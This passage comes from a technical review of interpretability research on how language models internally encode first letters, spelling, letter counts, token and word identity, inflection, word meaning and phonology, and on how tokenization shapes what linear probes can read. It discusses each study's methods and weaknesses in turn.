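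GPT-J therefore uses these directions, which are largely separate from meaning. They can't be its only source of first-letter information, since it still named the first letter of "contact" correctly even at k = 29.

### Where spelling begins

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, traced information about letters through the layers of four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used single tokens of at least five letters, so that the way a word was split into tokens couldn't reveal its spelling. With three examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.9% correctly.

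Non-linear probes on the embeddings did less well. They predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but were less accurate with each later letter. In Amber they did badly even on the first letter, although the model wrote it correctly more than 94% of the time. The embedding is Amber's only information about which token it has received, so the later layers must be able to derive the letter from it, perhaps as a memorised fact.

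Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes on each layer while the models were spelling. To probe for the third letter of "token", for example, they gave the model "token: t o" and read the hidden state at "o", where the model is about to write "k". In all models but Amber, probe accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and then jumped at what they call the breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through LLaMA3-8B. By the last layer, probe accuracy was close to the model's own spelling accuracy. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer is also the layer that attends most to the original token.

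They conclude that the embedding doesn't contain the full spelling and that the later layers reconstruct it. The comparison slightly favors the later layers, because their probes have more information. When the model is about to write "k", it has already written "t" and "o", which narrow down what can follow. In the last layers, the probe is also reading the model's prediction of the next letter. The breakthrough may therefore mark the layer where a letter reaches the position at which the model writes it, after an earlier layer has recovered it at another position.

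Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) test these positions separately in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on new words. One set of probes read the word itself in a sentence that contains no question about it, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears there. Other probes read the end of that sentence, or the end of a prompt that asks for the property. The table gives average accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt. The floor is the best score from predictors that use only the word's length and its unordered set of letters, excluding any that would give the answer away.

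| Property | Floor | At the word, no question | End of prompt, no question | End of prompt, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 46% | 97% | 89% | 99% |
| Last letter | 55% | 86% | 66% | 90% |
| Most frequent letter | 44% | 61% | 53% | 73% |
| Word length | 36% | 37% | 39% | 56% |

A word's first and last letters can be clearly read from the model's activations at that word, whether or not the prompt asks about them. The embedding already contains a little over half of the above-floor information about the first letter and about 73% of that about the last. Larger models don't reliably hold more information about either letter.

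The question adds information at the end of the prompt, and it does add more in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the end of the prompt held less information about the last letter than the word did, but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more. The growth occurs only in the second half of the network, after an early peak that is similar in all models. This matches the two peaks Hiraoka and Inui found. About 70% of the gain for the last letter appears only if the prompt asks specifically for that letter.

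Acharya and colleagues did not run interventions, so their results don't show whether the late layers compute something new, combine several tokens, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. Word length is the clearest case for late computation, because a probe can barely read it at the word but scores well above the floor once the prompt includes a request for it.

Whether the question comes before or after the word matters less here than it did for the filter heads, which can flag each fruit in a list if the question comes first. Putting the question first made the word's last letter slightly easier to read from the word's own tokens. But changing the preceding words from "The word" to "In the word" had a similar effect, so there is no sign that the models flag letters in advance.

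### Which letters, and in what order

Hiraoka and Inui say in a footnote that they used non-linear probes because a linear one could not extract letters from the embeddings. This seems to contradict the results on GPT-J, but the tasks differ. MW and JB's first probes tested whether a token contains an r anywhere, while Hiraoka and Inui's had to identify the letter in a specific position, such as the third.

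GPT-J's mistakes suggest how the first could be linear and the second not. As MW and JB pushed embeddings further from the first-letter direction, the first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 42% of cases, the third in 24% and the fourth in 11%. One would expect this if an embedding were roughly a sum of letter directions with shrinking weights. For "boat" it might look like

x ≈ u_b + ½ u_o + ¼ u_a + ⅛ u_t + everything else

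A linear probe can detect an o by reading along u_o, and it can find the first letter by picking the largest of the 26 readings. It can't find the second letter, which has the second-largest reading, because its score for o can only rise or fall steadily as the reading for o grows. A small non-linear network can find it by comparing the readings with each other. This is only a sketch, since nobody has shown that embeddings have this form.

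It also can't be the whole explanation, because the footnote makes no exception for first letters. Acharya and colleagues' linear probes read the first letter from the embedding layer with about 73% accuracy, averaged over models that include close relatives of three that Hiraoka and Inui used. MW and JB report that linear probes for second and third letters worked to varying degrees in GPT-J. The cause may therefore be something in how Hiraoka and Inui trained their linear classifier.

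Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of the training data but not test tokens, which weakens their figures too. If "walking" and "singing" both end in the token "ing", a probe can learn to associate that token with g. Overall, a token's first letter and whether it contains a given letter seem to be linearly encoded in at least some embeddings, but the evidence on the order of the remaining letters is mixed.

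### Counting in one step and in writing

When MW and JB asked GPT-J whether the word "peace" contains a g, it answered yes, as it did to nearly every such question. Yet when it spelled the word or listed its letters, its output contained no g. Spelling takes one pass through the network per letter, and each letter the model writes becomes a separate token in its context, which it can then attend to directly. A one-word answer requires it to retrieve and compare all the letters in a single pass.

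In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied the single-pass case in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. The base models were right about a third of the time, which is chance level, and the Qwen and Gemma ones nearly always answered "1". But linear probes on the last token of the word predicted the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. The researchers also translated the hidden states at each layer into output probabilities and found that the last layers shift probability away from the right count. They conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it.

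The probes may overstate what the models have computed. A word with three e's is usually long, so a probe can partly predict the count from length. In Acharya and colleagues' first version of a counting task, length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time against a baseline of 31%, and the probes beat the floor in only 2 of 16 models. They then rebuilt the task so that probes could not use length, repeated letters or the choice of letter as shortcuts. In this version, the probes beat a floor of 40% in 14 models, by up to 26 points. The models therefore contain information about the count, but it is probably weaker than Datta and colleagues' figures suggest. A last layer that favours "1" might also be defaulting to that guess because no clear count has reached it.

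Datta and colleagues found no improvement with model size, but larger models do better on other letter tasks. With three examples in the prompt, Acharya and colleagues' probes outperformed the models' own answers about the last letter by 42 points in the smallest models and by about one point in the largest, where the probes were almost perfect. On the rebuilt counting tasks, the gap remained 10 to 15 points at every model size.

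*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that include judging the length of a string, finding a letter in it, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. On these four tasks, configurations with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results. Accuracy on string length in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. The models did much worse at extracting the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, where the best score was 6.75%.

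Written reasoning doesn't always help. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 95% to 89%. When models had to give the length of English words without worked examples and answered directly, their accuracy fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words split into six or more tokens. When they reasoned first, it fell from 100% to 75%. The two groups contain partly different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. These scores, like any miscount by an older model, are poor evidence of limits on the much stronger models of late 2026.

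Familiarity with a word also affects how much information a model encodes about its letters. *SubTokenTest* (2026) probed Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for letter counts at the last token of a string and found the most information for normal words, less for misspelt ones, and the least for random letters. In Larni and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models usually judged the length of random strings at least as well as that of English words. The results are compatible because tokenizers split random strings into shorter tokens. A model can attend to all of these tokens when it answers, but the probe reads only the last one.

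### A feature that skips "short"

Linear probes identify first letters so well that they provide a good standard for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the two on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, they found a feature that appears to represent "starts with s", with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most tokens that begin with s but not on "short", even though the linear probe detects the s and the model can spell the word. Another feature, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

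Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the SAE's training, which rewards low total activation. Suppose the hidden state at "short" is s + t, where s represents starting with the letter s, t represents everything specific to the word, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each needs activations of 1 and 1, a total of 2. If its second feature instead points along s + t, that feature can reconstruct the state alone with an activation of √2, about 1.41, and the "starts with s" feature can stay off. This doesn't worsen reconstruction elsewhere, because "short" always starts with s. In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the first absorbed the second.

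Gemma-2-2B uses its "short" feature to identify S as the first letter. The feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it is about five times as active. Switching it off affected the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the experimenters removed the part of it that lies along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

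The gap is therefore in the SAE. The model itself represents "starts with s" along the same direction in "short" as in other words. A person who labels the feature from its most active examples would never notice that "short" is missing, and a feature that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps. Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, more often in larger and sparser ones, and none of the SAEs they compared with the linear probe performed as well as it did. They count only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature replaces it, so the true rate is probably higher. Their method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention heads have moved the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

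## What happens to the identity of tokens and words across layers?

The most literal thing a model could represent about a word is which tokens it consists of. Each token has its own embedding, so this information is complete at the input. But at the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens, token identity becomes unrecoverable by linear probes within a few layers, even though later layers only add to the hidden state.

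### Token erasure

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the model has to learn what the whole sequence means. The same is true of a name like "Space Needle". "Space" could also be followed by "Station", and the model doesn't have the full name until the last token, "le".

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, asked what the hidden state at such a last token contains. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe took the hidden state at one position and predicted the token there, the next token, or one of the three before it.

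They then tested the probes on the names of people, places and works. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy in identifying that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", the drop occurred at "Wars" but not at "Star". The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign of an internal vocabulary. They think the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

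If that is right, erasure should reveal which sequences the model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues score a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q as

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (2n + 1)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum runs over each position in the sequence and, for each position, the two tokens before it. A drop adds to the score if the token is in the sequence and subtracts from it otherwise. For example, the tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" scores lower than the full word because the state at "g" also loses "Cal", which is outside that sequence.

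The score is poor at identifying multi-token words and names. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45% were multi-token words or names, and it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. In another sample, one of the highest-scoring sequences was a row of 72 equals signs. For Llama-3-8b, whose token vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and many were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". These results don't undermine the average effect, but they make it hard to treat erasure as a reliable sign that the model represents a sequence as a unit.

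### How fragments become a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found more direct evidence that models assemble whole words. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier that compares each hidden state with its nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at the last token, in layer 13 of Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, so the model isn't just detecting that certain tokens often occur together.

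Kaplan and colleagues also split ordinary single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which embedding was nearest to the hidden state at the last piece. Around layer 15, the nearest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time, compared with about 40% when a typo had caused the split.

The tokenizer always splits words like "unhappiness", so they have no single embedding to compare a hidden state with. Kaplan and colleagues instead put the last token's hidden state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the whole word.

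*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) later examined the mechanism. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. To find out what each component contributes, the study compared pairs of artificially split words in Llama-2-7b. The model recovers "poor" from "po" and "or", but largely fails to recover "error" from "err" and "or". The study measured recovery by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the state at the last piece and the state for the same word as a single token. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" and 0.48 for "error".

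"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so only attention can bring in the difference between them at that position. When Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved towards "poor". In the second layer, such patches closed 53% of the gap to a successful run. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward block's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last.

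Words split into more pieces take slightly more layers to complete, since information has to pass through the pieces in between, but even six-piece words were mostly complete by layer 6 of 32. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps occupied 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

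The two studies disagree about the feed-forward step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward block's output up and down, found that success changed smoothly, and concluded that the block doesn't look up a stored entry. This doesn't seem to follow, because they scaled the output after the block had computed it, and scaling a looked-up vector would also have a smooth effect. Their method also compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it can't show how the model handles words that have no such version, such as "northeastern".

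### Are the tokens really gone?

Despite the term "erasure," the repetition experiment suggests that the model has not discarded the tokens. Llama-2-7b could write all the tokens of a word from one hidden state, taken from the same range of layers in which the probes can no longer recover them. The state probably identifies the word, which lets the model retrieve its tokens much as it retrieves the letters of a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result for names, in which a method called Entity Lens reconstructs a multi-token name from the model's representation of the entity.

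Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different texts different hidden states, which is also a reason to doubt that token identity is lost. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the recovery problem has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. But the proof applies to any difference between two vectors, however small, so it doesn't show that the model's own components can use the information.

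Erasure is therefore better understood as a change of format. The probes learned how token identity is encoded at typical positions, but it is encoded differently at the end of a word. Token identity is thus not abstract across positions, in the first section's sense. The word's earlier tokens also remain readable at their own positions, where token induction heads can copy them.

Hidden states may become more tied to specific tokens again at the output. *TokDrift* (2025) compared Qwen-32B's hidden states for code before and after changes to naming or spacing that altered the tokens. The cosine similarity between the two versions' hidden states was almost zero at the input, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the last layer, where the model has to predict particular tokens.

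### Dictionary form and inflection

"Walk" and "walked" share a dictionary form, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection, the past tense. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested how well a linear probe and a small neural network could recover each property from every layer of 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages.

In English, the linear probe identified a word's dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers. Accuracy declined with depth, most in BERT-like models and least in large models that predict text from left to right. In Turkish, dictionary-form accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection stayed above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was between 80% and 90%.

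Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its real accuracy minus its accuracy on this control task. For inflection, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. For the dictionary form, it was close to zero at all depths, so the probe did no better than one that had memorised an arbitrary label for each word. High accuracy in the early layers therefore shows that the hidden state still identifies the word, but it isn't evidence that "walk" and "walked" share a direction. The later decline in accuracy means that the word becomes harder to identify with a linear probe.

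The neural network recovered the dictionary form slightly more often than the linear probe at most depths. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity is encoded increasingly non-linearly in later layers. However, the network was also better at learning the random labels, so its selectivity was lower, and some of its advantage must come from memorisation. The decline may also partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since there are thousands of dictionary forms, many of them rare, and only a few inflections.

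The inflection result has a different problem. English usually marks the past tense with "-ed", so a probe could succeed by detecting the spelling. Li and Subramani didn't separately examine forms that serve two grammatical functions. They shifted "jumped" towards "jumping" by adding a vector to its hidden state, but they judged success by their own probe rather than by the model's output. Even by this measure, steering worked less well in the middle layers of some models, such as Qwen2.5, although inflection was still easy to decode there. A few enormous values dominate the hidden states in these layers.

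### From word frequency to emotion

A word's dictionary form and inflection reveal little about what it means to people. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of ten models to predict 58 measures from psychology for held-out words. These included how common, concrete, and pleasant a word is, and how strongly people associate it with smell or touch. Five of the models were BERT-like encoders, which process a whole sentence at once, and five were left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

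To summarise where each feature is readable, they calculated a centre of mass:

COM = Σ λ(ℓ) s(ℓ) / Σ s(ℓ)

λ(ℓ) is the depth of layer ℓ as a fraction of the network, and s(ℓ) is how far the probe's selectivity there exceeds that of the worst layer. Word frequency and similar properties had early centres, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning had later ones. The order was broadly similar across models, with rank correlations above 0.3 for every pair and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type.

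These positions depend on the method used to extract a word's vector. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three methods: giving the model the word alone, putting it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and averaging its vectors over 50 natural sentences. With the word alone, selectivity was lowest for every feature and peaked later and more sharply. With context, probes kept 80% to 90% of their best selectivity through much of the network. The order of the centres is therefore better evidence of a gradual shift than of separate stages for form and meaning.

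The last layer was not the best for any feature in any model. In the left-to-right models, the best layer was in the final fifth in under 1% of cases. For encoders, this share was 7% by selectivity but 30% by the probes' raw performance. Many people use a text's final-layer vector to summarize its meaning, but these results suggest that an earlier layer would usually work better.

### One word in two grammatical classes

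"Walk" can be a noun or a verb with no change in spelling or tokens, which avoids the problem with "-ed". A model could represent "walk" as a verb by adding a general verb component to a general "walk" component, or it could have a separate representation for this particular combination. Linguists have long argued over which kind of representation people use. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both in *Everyone Was Right*.

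They took 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb in a collection of English sentences, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. For each word in each class, they averaged the hidden states over at least ten occurrences. They then split these averages in the same way as the red and blue shapes used for the abstraction score, with grammatical class in place of shape and the word in place of colour. This gives a common part, a word part, a class part g, and an interaction part I that is specific to a word in a particular class, such as "walk" as a verb.

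Houghton and colleagues estimated each part separately on two halves of the data and counted only what was consistent across both, to keep random variation between sentences out of the interaction.

The table gives each part's share of the three parts' total squared length at the deepest layer, for the largest model in each of two families. BabyLM models learn from a small amount of text of the kind available to children, and Pythia models learn from about 300 billion tokens. The cosine, calculated here from the shares, compares one word's verb-minus-noun (or object-minus-subject) difference with another's.

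| Contrast and model | Word | Class | Interaction | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, BabyLM-1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 0.31 |
| Noun or verb, Pythia-1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 0.25 |
| Subject or object, BabyLM-1.3B | 89.4% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.37 |
| Subject or object, Pythia-1.4B | 82.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 0.45 |

The cosine is an average version of the abstraction score. All words share g, while their interactions cancel out on average, so the typical cosine is about ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖I‖²). For part of speech in Pythia-1.4B, this gives a score of about 0.25. The model has a shared direction for "verb", but most of what changes when "walk" becomes a verb is particular to "walk".

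The interaction is almost absent at the embedding layer and grows with depth, so the model builds it from context. The preceding word, such as "a" or "to", doesn't fully explain it. A linear map trained on other words to predict each hidden state from the one before it explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction.

Houghton and colleagues argue that such word-specific structure can arise even when a language is perfectly regular. They trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interactions. On those languages, networks with a non-linear layer still developed an interaction in 45% of cases, against 5% expected by chance. But the interaction's typical share was about 0.6%, far below the 25% in Pythia-1.4B. Much of the interaction in real language may arise simply because a noun and a verb with the same form often differ in meaning, as in "read a book" and "book a table".

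The interaction also limits what removing a direction can achieve. After Houghton and colleagues subtracted each word's average and removed the shared class direction, a probe trained separately for each word could still distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time in Pythia-1.4B. By contrast, removing the direction for "a" and "an" from token embeddings left linear probes unable to detect the distinction. The tests differ, however, because the article probes had to work for all words at once, and a probe of that kind would miss most of what is specific to "walk".

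## How does tokenization change what a probe can read?

How a tokenizer splits a word affects what a probe can read, even though Llama-2-7b can reassemble "cats" from "ca" and "ts" by the middle of the network. Most of the evidence concerns sound and spelling, but some concerns meaning.

### Probing six models for sound

In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained linear probes on six text-only models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every probe read the hidden state at the last token of the input. One classified word pairs as rhyming or non-rhyming, using 200 of each. The rhyming pairs, such as "night" and "kite", differed in their last three letters. Two other probes predicted the pronunciation and the syllable count of 2,000 common words. Liao and Shi trained each probe on 80% of the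 examples, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B by depth, where 0% is the embedding layer. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

| Property | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
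| Rhyme (accuracy) | 72.5% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Pronunciation (R²) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Syllable count (R²) | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

When random vectors replaced the hidden states, accuracy on rhyme was about 50% and R² was around zero or below. Larger models generally did better, but the best syllable probe reached 0.63 in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.58 in Mistral-7B.

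The rhyme scores overstate how much the model represents about rhyme. The embedding of the last token can't contain information about the first word of the pair, yet a probe on that embedding gets 72.5% right, presumably because some words or endings are more common among the rhyming pairs. Comparing against random vectors can't reveal this shortcut. So at most the rise from 72.5% to 79.8%, rather than the whole rise from 50%, is evidence that Llama-3.1-8B compares the two sounds.

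The pronunciation scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Liao and Shi numbered the 39 English phonemes and had the probe predict eight numbers per word, with zeros after the word's end. The numbering is arbitrary, but a linear probe has to treat phoneme 12 as halfway between 11 and 13, so it could score badly even on a model with perfect information about pronunciation. The zeros also raise the score of a probe that can detect only the word's length. Liao and Shi acknowledge that a more complex probe would suit the task better, but they wanted to avoid one that could learn pronunciation by itself.

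### Separating the letters

Llama-3.1-8B normally receives "boy" as one token, but in "b/o/y" each letter gets its own token. Liao and Shi rewrote the rhyming pairs this way and trained new probes on them. They also tested two ByT5 models, which take in bytes, so each English letter is already a separate unit. The table gives the accuracy of the rhyme probes.

| Model | Embedding layer, ordinary text | Best layer, ordinary text | Best layer, with slashes |
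|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 56.0% | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 63.4% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-neo (2.7B) | 68.2% | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral (7B) | 64.5% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 71.4% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.5% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-small (300M) | 45.5% | 80.1% | – |
| ByT5-base (580M) | 45.5% | 81.0% | – |

Both of Llama-3.1-8B's best scores come from one-fifth of the way through the network. Commas (86.7%) and dots (85.2%) work about as well as slashes at that depth. Slashes helped at every depth except the embedding layers of the three largest models, where the probe has access to only the final letter, and the last layer of Llama 3.

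One explanation is that when every letter has its own token, the model can attend to each vowel and consonant separately instead of recovering the letters from an embedding in which only the first letter is easy to read. But the slashes also change the text, give the model more positions to compute at, and make it easy to count the letters in each word.

Some of the gain from slashes may come from the probe using the length of the words. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so with slashes, the last token's vector at the embedding layer contains only the final letter and the total length of the pair. The probe still gets 71.7% right, compared with 56.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings don't include position. The rhyming and non-rhyming pairs therefore probably differ in length. Matching the two groups for length would show whether this contributes to the gain.

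When Liao and Shi asked models whether two words rhyme, slashes did not reliably improve the models' answers. A change in tokenization can therefore make a property easier to decode without making the model better at using it. The direction for "a" and "an" showed a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it can answer.

### Models trained on bytes or phonemes

Rhyme probes score higher on ByT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, than on GPT-neo with ordinary text, even though GPT-neo is nine times as large. ByT5-small roughly matches the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Its score is also easier to interpret because the probe can't use the last word as a shortcut at the embedding layer. Both ByT5 models score exactly 45.5% there, as one would expect if every input ends with the same marker. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bytes, because ByT5 also differs from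 the other models in its architecture and training data. Llama 3.1 scored higher than either ByT5 model when slashes separated the letters, so a model trained on ordinary tokens can make good use of separate letters.

Models can also be trained on transcribed sounds. *Phonological Representations in Language Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, does this for 31 languages, using the kind of speech children hear. Each token already identifies a sound, so reading the sound from its embedding would show little about what the model has learned. The thesis instead probes for word boundaries and for distinctive features, properties shared by a class of sounds, such as the vibration of the vocal cords in b, d and g. Nothing in the input marks b and d as similar, so a model has to learn this from the contexts where they occur. The thesis reports that the probes reveal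 such learned structure. It also finds that training on transcribed sounds is workable, though it affects performance on grammar and language understanding.

### Counting syllables or counting tokens?

A tokenizer looks for frequent strings of letters, which often cross syllable boundaries. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch with the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word with n + 1 letters has n gaps between letters. Let bᵢ be 1 if the tokenizer cuts at gap i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ record the syllable boundaries in the same way. Then

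STAD = Σ |bᵢ − cᵢ| / n

"Musical" has six gaps between letters. Its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal", so c = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A tokenizer that splits it into "mus" and "ical" gives b = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The two vectors differ at the second, third and fourth gaps, so STAD is 3/6, or 0.5. If the tokenizer left "musical" whole, it would miss both syllable boundaries, and STAD would be 2/6, or 0.33. A word kept whole has a STAD of 0 only if it has one syllable.

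Liao and Shi trained separate probes for 1,000 aligned words (STAD of 0) and 1,000 misaligned words (STAD above 0.25). One-fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the R² for syllable count was 0.936 for aligned words and 0.783 for misaligned words. The R² for pronunciation was 0.325 for aligned words and 0.304 for misaligned words.

The large gap for syllables is weaker evidence than it looks, because every syllable in an aligned word is one token and the probe can find the number of syllables by counting tokens. BERT's results strongly suggest that probes do this. At its embedding layer, which contains token identity and position but no context, R² was 0.999 for aligned words and 0.404 for misaligned ones. GPT-neo, which also adds position vectors, scored 0.945 on aligned words at the embedding layer. GPT-2 scored only 0.027 at that layer, which is hard to explain, but 0.980 at one-fifth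 depth.

R² also depends on how much syllable counts vary within a sample. In the random sample of 2,000 words, R² at the same depth of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.713, lower than in either of the selected groups. The 0.783 for misaligned words is still fairly good evidence that the model encodes something related to syllable count, although the number of letters would also predict syllable count quite well.

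Pronunciation is the fairer comparison, because the number of tokens doesn't directly give the answer. Most models do slightly better on aligned words on this task too. Mistral shows no clear pattern, with 0.212 for aligned and 0.214 for misaligned words at one-fifth depth. BERT shows no consistent advantage for aligned words in either task after the early layers. Liao and Shi suggest this may be because BERT attends to text in both directions, but they didn't test this explanation.

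The design is correlational, since the two groups contain different words. Misaligned words have more relatives in other languages, as "musical" does in Czech "muzikál" and Finnish "musikaali". Liao and Shi conjecture that such words have unusual letter sequences, which tokenizers split in odd places. Misaligned words may therefore be hard for reasons other than where they are split. An experiment could separate these explanations by splitting the same word at its syllable boundaries and then elsewhere, with the same number of tokens each time.

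The models' own answers about pronunciation and syllables were also more accurate for aligned words. To improve those answers without replacing the tokenizer, Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,200 examples about sound and 3,000 ordinary conversations, many with phonetic transcriptions added. The model improved on all three tasks and lost about one percentage point on each of two general benchmarks.

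### Accidental clues to meaning

Tokens can also distort judgements of meaning. Many Chinese characters contain a radical, a component that hints at the character's meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the "grass" radical. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and characters with the same radical often share the first two because Unicode orders characters by radical. When a tokenizer splits a character, the first token is therefore an accidental and imperfect clue to its radical. Two characters with the same first GPT-4 token share a radical about 70% of the time, compared with 2% for random pairs.

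Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested cases where a shared first token is a misleading clue to meaning. The Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone" begin with the same GPT-4o token, but one contains the "horse" radical and the other the "bone" radical. Without mentioning radicals, Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to rate how similar pairs of characters are in meaning, from 1 to 5. Sharing a first token raised the rating by 0.59 points in GPT-4, 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama, after controlling for whether the characters share a radical and how similar their meanings are according to separate word vectors.

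Giving each character its own token removes the clues that shared tokens provide, both misleading and useful. Haslett showed GPT-4 pairs of characters that share a radical and asked whether they do. GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.99 when each character was three tokens long and 0.22 when each was a single token. However, almost all the three-token pairs also shared their first byte, so GPT-4 may just have been comparing tokens.

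European languages show a smaller effect. The French verbs "portons", "sortons" and "entrons" all end in "-ons", but in GPT-4's tokenizer the last token is "ons" for the first two and "rons" for the third. When asked which of five such words was unlike the others, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the one with the different final token 34% of the time and Llama chose it 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

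Haslett tested the models' answers rather than their hidden states, but the results imply a risk for semantic probes. If most animal names in a training set share a token, a probe for "is an animal" may learn to detect that token instead of the meaning. It would then do well on held-out names with the same token and fail on the rest.

### The same text in different tokens

Experimenters can isolate the effect of tokenization more cleanly by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is split into tokens. A vocabulary that contains "probable" usually also contains "prob" and "able", so an experimenter can bypass the tokenizer and give the model those two tokens instead. During training, the model almost always sees the standard split.

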